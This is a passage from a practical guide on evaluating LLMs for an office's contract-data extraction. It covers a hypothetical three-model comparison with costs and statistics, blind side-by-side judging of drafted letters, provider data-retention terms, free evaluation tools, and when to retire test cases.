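- Only the 40 random contracts count in the choice between models.
- The office rejects any model that reports a sum when the contract states none, because somebody might pay it.
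- It switches to the cheapest remaining model, counting corrections, if that saves at least 10 cents per contract. Otherwise it keeps the current one.

### 540 trials

Running each of three models on 60 contracts three times makes 540 trials. The average contract has 20,000 tokens, and each answer uses 1,000, including the model's reasoning. The prices per million tokens come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum that listed them for the three GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. The results don't describe any real model.

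| | Input price | Output price | Cost per trial | Cost of 180 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | $4.00 | $20.00 | 10 cents | $18.00 |
| Current model | $2.00 | $12.00 | 5.2 cents | $9.36 |
| Small model | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.52 cents | $0.94 |

The final run costs about $28. Five rounds of tuning on 20 contracts add about $16. The bill could be lower because OpenAI charges less for cached input, which is text its systems have recently processed.

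Staff time costs far more. This estimate assumes that about a quarter of the trials fail.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing the decision, the criteria and the rule | 2 |
| Drawing 80 contracts and replacing personal data, at 6 minutes each | 8 |
| Recording the correct answers, at 12 minutes each | 16 |
| Having a second person answer 20 of the contracts | 4 |
| Setting up the software and tuning the prompts | 8 |
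| Reading the failures, at 3 minutes each | 7 |
| Total | 45 |

At $30 an hour, that is $1,350, about 30 times the cost of the tokens. Dropping from three runs to one makes little sense because it would save less than $20.

In the results below, cost per correct answer is the cost of a trial divided by the success rate on the random contracts.

| | Large model | Current model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
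| Correct on random contracts | 111 of 120 (92.5%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 93 of 120 (77.5%) |
| Correct on past failures | 42 of 60 (70%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Token cost per correct answer | 10.8 cents | 5.8 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Cost per contract, with corrections | $0.48 | $0.55 | $1.13 |

The small model's tokens cost little, but it gets 22.5% of the random contracts wrong, and at $5 per correction its mistakes add $1.12 to the cost of each contract. It also reported a sum for several contracts that stated none, so the office rejects it. The large model never did this, but it saves only about 8 cents per contract, less than the 10 cents the rule requires, so the office keeps its current model.

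If the office had pooled all 60 contracts, the small model would have scored 70% and the current model 68%. The current model would have scored lower even though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes on ordinary contracts, because a third of the pooled test would be contracts it had failed on before.

The choice between the large and current models is less certain than the table suggests. The large model did better on three of the 40 random contracts, worse on two and equally well on the rest. The 95% interval for its lead runs from about −6 to +11 points, so switching could cost the office 37 cents per contract or save it 52. If the office had no current model and had to choose one today, it could reasonably pick the large one. The office could also draw more random contracts, but it should decide how many before looking at the new results, because adding cases until one model wins can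 produce a winner by luck.

Whether the test was worth $1,350 depends on how many contracts the office handles. At 500 a month, choosing the small model for its cheap tokens would have cost this office about $3,500 a year more than keeping the current one. With only 50 a month, the loss would have been about $350 a year, and a quick look at a dozen contracts might have been enough.

Reading the failures can be more useful than the comparison. Half of the current model's failed trials on the random contracts came from two contracts with an amendment at the back, where the model reported the old end date. An extra line in the prompt may fix this. The office should develop that line on the tuning contracts and check it on new ones, because the two amended contracts from the final set have now influenced the prompt.

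Olson's *Why Custom Evals Matter for Production LLMs* describes a similar result from a real project, an app that helps young children learn to pronounce letters and sounds. His team labelled more than 500 recordings from noisy classrooms. When OpenAI released a new audio model, it did better on some sounds and worse on others, and the team decided that the overall gain wasn't worth the work and risk of switching. The recordings also showed that classroom microphones were filtering out sounds such as "k" and "p" as background noise. The team fixed this by buying better headsets, without changing the model. Olson co-founded a company that sells evaluation products, and he gives no accuracy figures.

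### Letters and other work without one right answer

The office also has a model draft letters that explain contracts to clients. Many different letters could be good, so there is no answer key. A blind side-by-side comparison works better:

1. Take 30 past requests for letters, and have both models write one for each.
2. Remove model names, typical sign-offs and differences in layout that the office would standardise anyway.
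3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which letter appears on the left.
4. Have somebody who normally sends such letters pick the better one or declare a tie, and write down the reason.
5. Reveal which model wrote which letter only after the last verdict.

The random order matters because people may favour whichever letter they read first. If one model's letters were always on the left, that habit would look like a preference for the model. A second person should judge the same pairs separately. If the two often disagree, they may want different things from a letter, and averaging their judgments would hide this.

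Suppose the judge prefers the new model's letters 17 times and the current model's 9 times, with 4 ties. If the models were equally good, the 26 verdicts that weren't ties would split at least this unevenly 17% of the time, so this is only weak evidence for the new model. With 30 verdicts and no ties, only a split of 21 to 9 or wider would bring that figure below 5%.

The comparison shows which letter is better, but both may be bad. The office can also ask the judge whether they would send each letter with only small corrections, or it can mix in letters that its staff wrote, as GDPval did with professionals' work.

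Some parts of a letter do have right answers. For research reports, Anthropic recommends checking that the sources support each claim and that the report covers the key facts. The office can similarly check every date and sum in a letter against the contract and have the judge rate only the writing, so that good style can't make up for a wrong end date.

### What the provider can see and keep

A test on a commercial model sends the contracts to the company that runs it, so the office should read the terms before it uploads anything. OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API, the interface for developers, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *API and data retention* likewise rules out training on retained data without the customer's express permission. The two companies keep data for different periods, and the periods also depend on the feature. These were the terms in November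 2026:

| | OpenAI API | Claude API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting misuse | Not kept by default, but 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models |
| Batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Exceptions | Longer if the law or safety requires it | Up to 2 years if automated systems flag the content |

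The cheapest option can be the least private. Anthropic charges half price for batched requests, but a batch of contracts stays on its systems for 29 days. When the whole test costs $28 in tokens, the discount is hardly worth it for confidential documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer zero data retention, under which they don't store prompts or responses after processing a request, but customers have to apply for it. Anthropic doesn't offer it for its Fable and Mythos models without special authorisation. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system meant to let it keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's policy. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law, according to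 its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Free and paid access to a model can come with different terms. Under the 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google could use content from unpaid use to improve its products, and human reviewers could read it. Google promised not to use prompts or responses from paid use to improve its products. A team that tried out its test cases on a free plan could have exposed them before the real test began.

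Testing models from three companies involves three sets of terms, and using an LLM judge from a fourth adds another. The office grades answers with code on its own computer, so the providers receive the contracts but never the answer key. An LLM judge would have to receive the key to compare answers with it. If the contracts must not leave the building, the office can only test models that it runs itself, which leaves fewer to choose from.

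### Free tools

The office could run this test with a spreadsheet and a short script. Anthropic notes that many teams start this way and advises against spending long choosing software, because a framework is only as good as its test cases.

Promptfoo and Inspect are both free, and both work with commercial models and with models on the user's own computer. In Promptfoo, the user lists the models, prompts, test cases and checks in one file. OpenAI recommends Promptfoo but isn't neutral, because the Promptfoo team has joined OpenAI. Promptfoo has promised to maintain the open-source version and to keep supporting other companies' models. Inspect requires some knowledge of Python and includes a viewer for reading individual trials. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide, the test data is typically a table with one column for inputs and one for targets, which is how the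 office already keeps its contracts and answers.

Anthropic's list of tools includes Harbor, for agents that need a fresh computer system for every trial. It also includes Langfuse, an open-source program that teams can run on their own servers if their data has to stay in a particular place.

Promptfoo and Inspect can store a model's answer and reuse it when the same request comes up again. This saves money during development, but the office has to turn this feature off for the final run, because otherwise all three of its runs could return the same stored answer.

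Whatever tool a team uses, it should keep its test cases in files it controls. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 31 October 2026 as the date when tests on its hosted Evals product became read-only, and 30 November as the planned shutdown. In *Deprecation notice*, a customer, cboisen, could not find the export button that OpenAI's migration guide seemed to describe. The guide explains how to recreate an eval by hand and tells users to check any rebuilt grader, especially an LLM judge, before relying on it.

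### Repeating the test and retiring cases

After its decision, the office can rerun the past failures whenever it changes the prompt. The results are often hard to act on. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer describes testing a company's own agent automatically with every proposed change to the code. The signal is clear when all the tests pass or all fail, but most runs fall in between, so the team treats the results as guidance and doesn't let them block a change. The engineer is considering counting a test as passed if the agent succeeds at least once in three tries. That would stop many false alarms, but an agent that succeeds only half the time would still pass 88% of the time. For the contract register, the office would do better to compare average success rates before and after a prompt change.

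The office should retire a case when:

- the work has changed, for example because nobody uses that type of contract any more;
- experts still can't agree on the answer after clarifying the criteria;
- the case has become public, or somebody has used it to tune a prompt;
- it is a past failure that the system now passes every time, in which case it can move to the regression suite.

That last reason doesn't apply to the random contracts, because without the easy ones they would no longer be a random sample. The office should instead replace the whole random part, perhaps once a year, with a new random sample of recent contracts. If it runs the current model on both the old and the new contracts, it can tell whether a change in the score comes from the contracts or from the model.

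The office also has to repeat the test when a model maker retires the model it uses. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but sometimes only two weeks for a preview model. Once a model is retired, nobody can run it on new cases. The office should save every answer along with its score, so that it can regrade old answers if it finds a mistake in the answer key.

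Prices can change even faster. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). At Luna's old price, the small model in the example would have cost 3.4 cents in tokens per correct answer instead of 0.7. If the office saves the number of tokens each trial used, it can update the cost column without rerunning any trials.
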